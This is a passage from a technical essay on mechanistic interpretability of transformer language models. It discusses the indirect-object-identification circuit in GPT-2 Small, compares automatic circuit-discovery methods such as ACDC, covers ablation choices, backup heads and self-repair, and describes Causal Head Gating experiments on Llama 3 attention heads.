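With every head outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few weaker ones, came closer, within about 0.1 of the full model's value. A good faithfulness score is therefore not enough to determine which heads belong in the circuit.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. The two agreed when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But a search for the most damaging sets of heads found some that left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the whole effect. Evidently, components outside the circuit can produce much of the same effect. The analysis also left out the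 MLP blocks, although the model can't do the task when all of them after the first layer are removed.

The account did make one correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink, and the model wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23% of prompts. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, it did so on 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

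### Heads that lower the right answer

The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a more specific explanation, based on how head 10.7 behaves on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers favour repeating "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this mechanism, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. On IOI prompts, the word that earlier heads copy is the right answer, so suppressing it hurts performance,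 even though the head improves the model's predictions in general.

This is a problem for any method of finding the components needed for a task. Removing head 10.7 improves the IOI score, so the head appears harmful, but an accurate description of how the model handles these prompts has to include it.

### Three methods for finding a circuit

Conmy and colleagues used the IOI circuit and four others as an answer key for three automatic methods.

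One was the head importance score of Michel and colleagues, which they adapted to corrupted activations. Instead of scaling the output towards zero, the gate ξ now mixes the normal output C(x) of a component with its output C(x′) on the corrupted prompt:

gated output = ξ · C(x) + (1 − ξ) · C(x′)

Changing ξ moves the output along the line between the two, so the derivative with respect to the gate is the difference between the outputs multiplied by the gradient. With F for the measure of performance, the score becomes

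I_C = average over x of |(C(x) − C(x′))ᵀ · ∂F/∂C(x)|

Setting C(x′) to zero gives the original formula. In the invented model with heads A, B and C, head C writes 3 on every prompt, so its adapted score is exactly zero, as it should be for a constant. Without the absolute value, the formula is attribution patching, a fast approximation to replacing each activation in turn. Conmy and colleagues computed the score for MLP blocks and for each head's queries, keys and values, then kept the components with the highest scores.

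The second method, Subnetwork Probing, comes from *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021), which examined whether BERT represents grammar. Researchers usually test this by training a small network, called a probe, to read grammatical information from BERT's activations, but the probe may learn the grammar by itself. Cao and colleagues instead trained Hard Concrete gates, the kind Voita and colleagues used, to find a part of BERT that already does the task, with only a simple classifier on top.

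On dependency parsing, which links each word to the one it depends on, using gates to keep a selection of BERT's neurons scored 86.9, compared with 76.7 for a probe. Both methods scored about 54 when BERT's weights above the word embeddings were randomised, so the better result with gates seems to reflect what BERT had learned. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses much the same method. To search for circuits, Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier, trained the gates to keep the KL divergence from the full model low, and made closed gates pass corrupted activations instead of zeros.

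Their own method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), removes edges one at a time. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it tries replacing every incoming edge with its corrupted activation, and removes the edge for good if

KL(model, circuit without the edge) − KL(model, current circuit) < τ

The threshold τ sets how much extra error one removal may cause, so a higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Unlike the importance score, ACDC measures the effect of each removal and takes earlier removals into account. But it needs a run of the model for every edge it tests, and the result can depend on the order of the tests. On IOI, one run of ACDC took eight minutes and found nine heads, all among the 26 in the known circuit.

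None of the three methods handles an OR gate correctly. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads each write 1 and an MLP block computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output is 1 if either head is on. With both on, the expression inside the ReLU is −1, so small changes in either head don't affect the output, and both heads get an importance score of zero. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first and then has to keep the other. Subnetwork Probing also found only one of the two heads.

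### Scoring the methods against the answer key

Each method has a setting that controls the size of its circuit, so comparing single circuits would be unfair. Conmy and colleagues varied the setting and recorded the share of the answer key that each circuit included (the true positive rate) and the share of everything else it included (the false positive rate). Plotting the first rate against the second gives an ROC curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, is 1 for a method that finds the whole answer key before including anything else.

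For a simple ranking, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the answer key ranks above a randomly chosen non-member. If three of ten heads belong to the circuit and a method ranks them first, second and fifth, the first two rank above all seven non-members and the third ranks above five, so the AUC is 19/21, or about 0.90. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average. ACDC and Subnetwork Probing produce separate circuits rather than one ranking. Each circuit gives one point on the ROC curve, and Conmy and colleagues joined these points pessimistically, so an AUC below 0.5 doesn't always mean a method did worse than chance.

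These are all the results for IOI, with the highest in each row in bold:

| Measure optimised | Replacement | Compared by | Importance score | Subnetwork Probing | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | corrupted | nodes | 0.668 | 0.842 | **0.880** |
| KL divergence | corrupted | edges | 0.789 | 0.823 | **0.869** |
| Logit difference | corrupted | nodes | 0.728 | **0.797** | 0.777 |
| Logit difference | corrupted | edges | **0.836** | 0.707 | 0.589 |
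| KL divergence | zero | nodes | **0.671** | 0.605 | 0.458 |
| KL divergence | zero | edges | **0.792** | 0.486 | 0.539 |
| Logit difference | zero | nodes | **0.728** | 0.479 | 0.424 |
| Logit difference | zero | edges | **0.836** | 0.393 | 0.447 |

With KL divergence and corrupted activations, which Conmy and colleagues recommend, ACDC does best and the importance score does worst. The order is the same for two other circuits. One, in GPT-2 Small, completes prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year (the Greater-Than task). The other, in a four-layer model, fills in argument names in Python documentation. On the Greater-Than task, the importance score reached 0.642 for nodes, compared with 0.890 for ACDC.

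But the importance score wins five of the eight IOI comparisons. It beats ACDC by 0.836 to 0.589 on edges when both use the logit difference, and by 0.792 to 0.539 when both use KL divergence with activations set to zero. Its worst IOI result is 0.668, while both other methods fall below 0.45 in some settings, so someone who doesn't know the best settings in advance might reasonably prefer it.

The score may depend more on the replacement value than it appears to, though. Conmy and colleagues report 16 pairs of results for the score that differ only in the replacement value, and 14 of the pairs are identical to three decimal places. That looks suspicious, because switching to zeros replaces C(x) − C(x′) with C(x), which should usually change the ranking at least slightly.

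An overall winner is also hard to name. The course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024) give ACDC an overall AUC of 0.596, below the 0.692 of Subnetwork Probing. But averaging the edge results for the five circuits in Conmy and colleagues' main comparison puts ACDC first, at about 0.72, followed by the importance score at 0.71 and Subnetwork Probing at 0.66. Neither result gives ACDC a large lead. Atkinson and Prakash think ACDC's lasting contribution was the idea that circuit discovery can be automated and checked against known circuits, and that seems right.

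A method can have a high AUC and still produce a poor circuit, because the known circuit is such a small part of the model. For IOI, it contains 1,041 of about 32,000 edges. A method that finds all of them but also includes 5% of the other edges adds about 1,550 wrong ones, more than the circuit contains.

### Why the logit difference misleads ACDC

ACDC does much worse at finding IOI edges with the logit difference than with KL divergence, and negative heads probably explain part of the gap. Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, so ACDC counts the removal as an improvement. Conmy and colleagues found no threshold at which ACDC recovered the negative heads using the logit difference. It can also produce circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model on the same prompts.

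KL divergence penalises a circuit for being too confident as well as for being wrong, which should help ACDC keep these heads. But ACDC kept them only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included many heads Wang and colleagues hadn't identified.

The importance score should be less prone to this error because it takes an absolute value, which counts helpful and harmful heads alike. That could be one reason it does best on IOI edges when all three methods use the logit difference.

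### Circuits in scrambled networks

A method that searches thousands of possible circuits might by luck find one that reproduces a behaviour. Conmy and colleagues tested for this with reset networks, following the randomised BERT of Cao and colleagues. They shuffled the query, key and value matrices in each layer, which destroys what the network has learned but roughly preserves statistics such as the average size of its activations. They then used each method to search the scrambled network for a circuit that matched the original network's outputs, although there should be none to find.

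The behaviour tested was induction, continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, in a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks. All three methods matched the original much better when they searched the trained network than the scrambled one, so they do detect something the network learned. But the importance score and Subnetwork Probing also made progress on the scrambled network when they replaced activations with zeros, and Subnetwork Probing made some progress with corrupted activations, while ACDC made none with either.

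For Subnetwork Probing, the likely cause is that choosing gates by gradient descent is itself a kind of training. The importance score trains nothing, so its result needs another explanation. Perhaps zeroing parts of a scrambled network makes its predictions less extreme and so closer to any sensible model's. Either way, a circuit found with learned gates is more convincing if the same procedure fails on a scrambled copy of the model. The experiment used one small model, so it provides little evidence of how often false circuits turn up in GPT-2 Small.

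### How far to trust the answer key

All these AUCs are calculated as if the hand-made circuits were correct. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. To build the reference circuit for IOI, they connected every head of one type to every head of the next type in Wang and colleagues' diagram, then added all the connections between these heads and the MLP blocks. Nobody had tested most of those edges individually. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but measured its faithfulness by ablating heads.

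The circuit for Python documentation is a worse case. In the full model, the average logit difference in favor of the right argument name is 0.48. Replacing everything outside the answer key's 37 edges with corrupted activations lowers the difference to −1.6, which favors a wrong name. ACDC found a circuit of 98 edges with a difference of 0.32. An AUC counts every edge outside the answer key as a mistake, even when adding it makes the circuit work.

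The correct circuits are known for the two tiny transformers because they were compiled from programs. ACDC recovered both perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, which is the best evidence that it can find a true circuit. Its AUCs fell to 0.679 and 0.200 when it used corrupted activations instead. The importance score reached AUCs of only 0.679 and 0.577 on the edges of these models.

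A circuit's size also depends partly on how much of the behaviour researchers choose to reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, in a fine-tuned language model, reproducing 85% of the IOI behaviour took 1,000 edges, 90% took 4,000 and 95% took 16,000. A method could therefore look inaccurate simply because it targets a different percentage from the one used to define the known circuit.

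Researchers now also test AI agents that are supposed to find circuits by running experiments. A famous circuit is a poor test for these agents, because one that appears to rediscover it may just be recalling published descriptions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main types of heads in the IOI circuit from memory, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues.

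### Choosing the best replacement value

The replacement value changes the results so much that a principled way to choose it would help. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, starts from the question of how well the model could do without a component. They divide the damage from replacing an output into deletion, which removes information that later components need, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. If we replace a name mover's output on a prompt about Mary with its output on a prompt about Alice, the model loses the evidence for "Mary" and also gains false evidence for "Alice". Only the damage from deletion reflects what the component contributed.

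To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction when the component always outputs a, and L is a measure of how far apart the two predictions are, such as KL divergence. No formula gives a*, so they start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

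No replacement that ignores the prompt does less damage on average than a*. Zeros and means are constants, and a* is defined as the constant that does the least damage. Drawing the replacement at random from other prompts gives the average damage over many constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Since a* removes just as much information about the prompt as these methods do, any extra damage they cause must come from spoofing.

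On IOI, this extra damage was most of the total. For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as outputs from random prompts and 33% as much as means. It did 89% as much damage as corrupted activations, which come from a matching prompt with different names. These two methods also ranked components similarly, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 between zeros and corrupted activations. This suggests that well-matched corrupted prompts already avoid much of the problem. But they require a suitable partner for every prompt, which is hard to construct for most of what a language model does, whereas optimal ablation requires only a set of prompts.

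The choice of replacement value also affects how good the hand-made IOI circuit looks. With the other replacement values, Li and Janson found smaller circuits that were 84–85% closer to the full model's output than the hand-made circuit was. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% closer. They take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since people who had studied the mechanism closely chose the hand-made circuit. This inference is reasonable if the circuit is roughly right, but the same result can't then also be evidence that the circuit is right.

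The optimal constants are trained, so they raise a milder version of the concern about retraining. A constant can't carry information about which name is correct, but it can make names more likely in general. A circuit that works with optimal constants may therefore explain how the model favors "Mary" over "John" without explaining why it predicts a name at all.

In the invented model, optimal ablation correctly gives the constant head C no importance. It also gives none to head A, even though A signals a plural subject. If A always writes 1, the total at N is 6 for plural subjects and 4 for singular ones, and the output is right in both cases. Head B still carries the same information, so we can't see what A does until B is ablated too, even with the best replacement value for A.

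## Backup heads in GPT-2 and overlapping head sets in Llama 3

Removing a head does no visible damage if another head can do the same job, as with A and B in the invented model. A smaller model, with two heads and one neuron, shows how this makes the methods described so far give misleading results.

### Two heads that can replace each other

Suppose two heads write the numbers a and b, both equal to 1, and a later neuron outputs min(1, a + b), the smaller of 1 and their sum. The correct output is 1. Conmy and colleagues built the same function, an OR gate, into a tiny transformer.

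| Heads kept | a + b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Only a | 1 | 1 |
| Only b | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Each head looks useless when removed alone, but removing both destroys the output. Both heads also have gradient scores of zero, as in Conmy and colleagues' transformer, so a program that prunes all zero-scoring heads at once would break the model.

Learned gates avoid that mistake. Suppose training minimises the error, 1 − output, plus a penalty of 0.1 for each open gate. The total is 0.2 with both heads, 0.1 with one and 1 with neither, so the best solution closes one gate. Since the heads are interchangeable, which one survives depends on random noise in training. The pruned model works, but one head looks essential and the other useless, and a second run may reverse them.

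Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, treat the two heads equally. Start with every head removed, restore them one at a time in some order, and record how much each one improves performance when it returns. A head's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

φₕ = average over orders of [v(S and h) − v(S)]

S is the set of heads restored before h, and v(S) is the model's performance with only those heads in place. If a is restored first, the output rises from 0 to 1 and b then adds nothing. In the other order, b adds 1 and a adds nothing, so each head has an average value of one half. The values of all heads add up to the difference in performance between the full model and the model with no heads, so the contribution of a and b can't go uncounted, as it does when heads are removed one at a time.

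A value of one half doesn't reveal that the heads are redundant, though. If the neuron instead computed max(0, a + b − 1), the output would need both heads. The first head to return would add nothing and the second would add 1, so each would again get one half. The two cases differ in the interaction between the heads:

v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

This is −1 when either head is enough and +1 when the output needs both. In a real model, one could measure it for each pair with all the other heads in place. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs, so measuring them all is feasible. But this test can miss larger groups, because if three heads are interchangeable, removing any two does no damage.

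Exact Shapley values for 144 heads would require testing 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, so researchers average each head's effect over a sample of random orders in which heads are added back. Halfway through each order, half the heads are still missing, and the model may barely work. The values therefore depend partly on how a badly damaged model behaves.

Adding languages to a model of fixed size tends to lower its performance on all of them. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) used Shapley values to find which heads in multilingual transformers hurt performance on a target language. Removing those heads, without changing the other weights, improved performance on that language by up to 24.7%.

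### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found redundancy while checking whether their circuit for indirect object identification was missing any heads. Removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although it should have ruined the model's answers.

They then repeated path patching on the damaged model and found other heads that now wrote the right name directly to the output. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the undamaged model, four of these heads closely resemble the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the wrong name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Analyzing the undamaged model alone would not have revealed their role as backups.

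Some of the recovery doesn't depend on backup heads. McDougall and colleagues replaced what the circuit's two negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from a prompt containing three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended to the right name barely more than to the wrong one, with the gap in attention falling to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. So when the name movers are missing, the negative heads no longer specifically suppress the right name, which makes up for part of the loss.

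### Self-repair in larger models

Later studies call this kind of compensation self-repair and measure it by comparing a component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the component's output adds straight to the logit of an answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the component is ablated and all later components respond. Ablation can also break later components that rely on the missing output, which could make the total effect larger than the direct effect.

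*The Hydra Effect* found the opposite in a language model with 7 billion parameters, where the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most layers and prompts. The experiments used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its outputs on other prompts.

The difference came from changes in later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's original answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely word, also lowered it less. For ablations at the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth, and when layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all of the response came from MLP blocks.

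A small model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a component writes x, a later component writes f, and the output is y = x + f. Normally x equals some input u. There are two ways in which removing x could leave y unchanged:

- In erasure, f = −x. The output is always 0, so the component's contribution never reaches it.
- In self-repair, f is 0 while x = u and becomes u when x is removed. The output is always u, and normally all of it comes from the first component.

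Ablating x and looking only at the output isn't enough to distinguish these cases. One also has to check what the later component writes before and after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text. They define the self-repair of a head as

self-repair = (change in the right word's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

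Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of what the head contributed.

Across several families of models, Rushing and Nanda found that for many heads in later layers, the rest of the model partly made up for the head's removal. Even for the same head, this repair varied widely from word to word. It ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's own contribution, and in the latter case removing the head raised the logit of the right word. For some heads with a large direct effect, that effect had no clear correlation with the damage from removing them.

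Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem. A few components have far larger effects than the rest, and a head whose effect is a hundred times another's still looks important if 70% of that effect is repaired. This argument seems right for the strongest heads, but it doesn't cover borderline heads or nearly complete repair. In GPT-2 Small, removing all three name movers together would have made them look like a minor part of the model.

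### Why models compensate

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads develop because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. However, the model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, although it could strengthen the effect in models trained with dropout.

Some self-repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. If a head writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. S then falls to S′, and the division makes everything that remains larger. For a head with no later heads or MLP blocks to affect, Rushing and Nanda derive

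change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

For example, suppose the right word's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% increase in the other contributions makes up for more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for a head in the last layer of the small model Pythia-160M, on the 2% of words where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these words when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they used the mean, and 100% when they used zeros. They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average, in many layers, but caution that the estimate is rough. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different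 quantity. Freezing S during the ablation removes the compensation from rescaling.

Another cause is that some neurons erase part of a head's output, and they stop doing so when the head is removed. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, the strongest one made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons were responsible on different prompts, so there is no fixed set of repair neurons to switch off.

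They also discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a guess at the next word, and each layer updates it to improve that guess. The first head able to do a task does it and leaves a signal that the task is done, which keeps later heads with the same ability inactive. If the first head is missing, the next one does the task.

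The backup name movers provide some evidence for this. They sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation, and they also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda note that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis can describe only part of a model's behavior.

Layers can also partly cancel one another in an undamaged model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the angle between the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, these vectors often partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer often added a vector similar to the missing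 output instead of one that opposed it.

Patrawala and colleagues leave open whether this has the same cause as self-repair. GPT-2 has backup heads but did not show cancellation between adjacent layers, so that cancellation can't be the only explanation for backup heads.

### Causal Head Gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) uses learned gates to classify the heads of Llama 3 models. A single set of gates can be ambiguous. If training rewards closed gates, both harmful and irrelevant heads end up closed. Without that reward, an irrelevant head's gate has no effect on the training loss, so it may stay open by chance.

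Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates under pressure in both directions. They freeze the model's weights and give each head a gate G between 0 and 1. Unlike Voita and colleagues' random gates, these have fixed values and can settle anywhere in the range. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(correct text) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the text, and the second pushes on the gates. The function σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid. It rises with G, so a positive λ pushes gates open and a negative λ pushes them closed. Nam and colleagues clip this term to keep it weaker than the prediction loss. They first fit the gates with λ = 0, then continue from that point twice. A positive λ gives the gate values G⁺, and a negative λ gives G⁻. Each head then gets three scores:

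| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | no change |

For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.05 has an irrelevance score of 0.90. The paper's running text swaps G⁺ and G⁻ in this formula, which would give the same head a score of 0.0025.

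The method can still label redundant heads inconsistently. In the two-head example, pressure to open leaves both gates at 1, while pressure to close shrinks them until they add up to 1. The penalty is then the same for any split, because σ⁻¹(1 − g) = −σ⁻¹(g) and the two terms cancel, so the result depends on the gates' starting values. One run might end with 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b, which makes a facilitating and b irrelevant, and another run might do the reverse.

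### Checking the three roles

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, using mathematical problems, commonsense questions, and questions about syntax. They repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds for each combination of model and task.

To check the scores, they started from the gates G⁺, ranked the heads by one of the three scores, and went down the list, comparing the model with those heads on and off. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, and removing irrelevant heads made almost no difference. Removing interfering heads made the correct text more likely until none were left.

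The result for irrelevant heads is the most useful because it shows that many of them can be removed together. But the experiment starts from the gates that produced the scores, so it tests the scores only in that setting. Removing a facilitating head might have a different effect in the unmodified model, where the interfering heads are fully active.

Nam and colleagues also identified important heads in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by transferring a head's activation from one prompt to another and checking how the answer changed, as two earlier studies had done. These heads had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. Because the comparison used each head's highest score across 10 or 20 runs, it supports the claim that the heads can take part in the task, but not that a single run would find them.

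Commonsense and syntax questions needed fewer heads than mathematics questions. On the first two tasks, about a quarter of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 and nearly two thirds had an irrelevance score that high, compared with 52.6% and 39.0% on mathematics. The distributions of scores were almost the same in all four models, but this doesn't mean that heads in the same positions have the same function.

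### How much the roles change between runs

The roles of individual heads were much less stable. These are the percentages of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model with a score of at least 0.5 in all ten runs and in at least one:

| Task | Facilitating in all runs | In at least one | Interfering in all runs | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Commonsense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
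| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 21.2 |

This model has 1,024 heads, so only about 14 facilitated syntax in every run, and about 700 did in at least one. A single run would give a long list of facilitating heads, many of which would not appear in another run's list.

The choice of heads wasn't completely random, however. If each of ten runs picked a quarter of the heads at random for syntax, about 95% of heads would be picked at least once, and almost certainly none would be picked every time. For mathematics, picking 52.6% at random in each run would mean that 99.9% of heads were picked at least once and 0.2% every time. The actual runs agreed much more than this, especially for mathematics, so some heads seem to matter consistently while others don't.

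The label "interfering" deserves the most caution. More than half the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model interfered with syntax in at least one run, but none did so in all ten. A head that is harmful only when certain other gates are closed may not be harmful in the original model.

### Separating examples from instructions

A set of facilitating heads doesn't show which part of a task each head helps with. To give the opposite of a word, for instance, a model must both identify the task as finding opposites and retrieve the answer. Nam and colleagues therefore developed a contrastive version of the method, which is meant to disable a model's ability to do a task when it is presented one way while preserving that ability when it is presented another way.

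They used six simple tasks, including finding antonyms, translating words from English to French, and changing nouns from singular to plural. One type of prompt gave ten worked examples. The other gave a written instruction and a single example. They fitted one set of gates to minimise

contrastive loss = loss on prompts to retain − loss on prompts to forget

Because of the minus sign, training favors gate values that raise the loss on the forgotten prompts. The original loss includes a penalty on the gates, but it appears in both terms of the published formula and cancels. Either that formula is incomplete or only the prompts pushed the gates to close.

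Nam and colleagues fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, so the gates couldn't succeed just by blocking particular answers. When they fitted the gates to preserve performance on ten-example prompts and disable it on instructions, accuracy on the singular-plural task fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. When they fitted the gates to preserve performance on instructions instead, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with examples, but also to 21% with instructions. Performance on the prompts they meant to preserve held up well for three of the six tasks when those were instructions, and for four when they were examples.

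This is good evidence that the model depends on partly different heads for the two types of prompt, but weaker evidence that those heads infer the task from examples or follow instructions, because the prompts also differ in length and layout. The gates may have disabled heads that handle these differences. Testing instructions padded to the same length, or examples in an unfamiliar layout, would help rule this out.

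### Alternative sets or leftover heads

Nam and colleagues conclude that the Llama models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for the same task. This would explain why the runs disagree, since each run could find a different set. But the runs could also disagree because the pressure to close gates is deliberately weak, so a head that makes almost no difference might stay open in one run and close in another. In that case, every run would keep the same few important heads, plus a different collection of heads that barely affect the result.

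Low overlap between runs fits both explanations. If two sets share 14 essential heads and each also contains 250 leftover heads that the other lacks, they have only 14 of 514 heads in common, or under 3%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as the existence of two circuits that both reproduce a behaviour within a set tolerance but share few connections. By that definition, the two sets would probably count as different circuits even if the 14 shared heads alone produced the behaviour.

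A better test would keep only the heads that two runs share and remove the rest. If the model still did the task, the heads found in only one run would be unnecessary. If it failed, even though each run's full set worked, the runs would have found different ways to do something the task requires. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the test could start with the 14 or so heads that facilitated syntax in all ten runs.

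Circuit methods can be unstable too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier evidence that EAP-IG, one of the methods in the Llama pruning comparison, can find substantially different circuits when rerun on the same data. The paper proposes a procedure based on 1,000 random deletions and tests it on image models with 40 seeds. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 97.3% of the parts found in either one.

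This shows that a better procedure can remove much of the variation between runs, but not whether the model has alternatives. Averaging thousands of runs of the two-head example would reliably give each head about one half, even though either head alone is sufficient.

Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent within a task. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Llama results, because a method that scores each head separately in the full model can give two interchangeable heads the same score every time, while gates that are penalized for staying open may keep either head and drop the other.

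Mixed datasets may also contribute. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for separate circuits on variants of the same task and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes similar evidence that different sentence templates led to different circuits for indirect object identification. The questions in Nam and colleagues' datasets are much more varied. Each run could therefore lose accuracy on a few kinds of question with little effect on its average, and those kinds might differ between runs. Comparing the runs' answers question by question would show whether this happens.

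### Removing whole groups of heads

Removing a group of heads can expose redundancy that removing heads one at a time misses, but a model has far too many possible groups to test them all. Wang and colleagues grouped the name movers because path patching had shown that they did the same job. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, instead looked for groups automatically by finding heads that tend to focus their attention on the same inputs.

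Xu recorded the largest attention weight of every head on 2,000 prompts and marked each value as above or below that head's median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate which heads tended to be above or below their medians together, and a clustering algorithm to group the heads by these connections. Finally, Xu set the outputs of all the heads in a group to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size.

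In the language model OLMo 1B, removing a group of ten heads lowered accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4% and raised the loss by 1.44. Removing any of five random groups lowered the loss slightly. The group of ten clearly matters, but all its heads were in the first two layers, while the random heads could come from any layer. Removing heads from the first two layers might do more damage in general.

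Another experiment on OLMo, using artificial repeated patterns, compared removing five chosen heads with removing random groups from the same layer. Removing the chosen heads raised the loss by 1.85, while removing random groups raised it by 0.60 on average, with wide variation. Removing all 16 heads in the layer raised it slightly less than removing the chosen five, by 1.78. This shows how strongly heads can interact, but the full model answered only 1% of these prompts correctly, so there was little successful behaviour to explain.

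The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. In Pythia 1B, removing a group of nine heads lowered the logit of the correct word by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later parts of the model reconstruct most of what the group contributed. A simpler possible explanation is that the other logits fell too. Lowering every logit by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the loss depends only on the probability of the correct word, so a lower logit alone is not evidence of damage. Rushing and Nanda avoid this problem by subtracting the average logit before comparing. The drop in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is better evidence that Pythia used the group.

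Heads that are active on the same prompts don't necessarily work together. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP units, Xu used clustering to find a group of 22 heads whose joint activity was unlikely to be due to chance. Removing them improved the model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.65 on the kind of prompt where Xu had found the group and by 1.25 on other prompts. Removing random groups lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20.

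Clustering by activity can also miss the redundancy that makes it necessary to remove heads in groups. A backup head may become active only when the main heads are missing, so clustering heads by their activity in an ordinary run may not group it with them. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by removing the main heads and then repeating the search. Xu's method could be extended in the same way, by clustering the heads again after each removal and testing whether the newly active ones can be removed too.

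## Pruning connections instead of components

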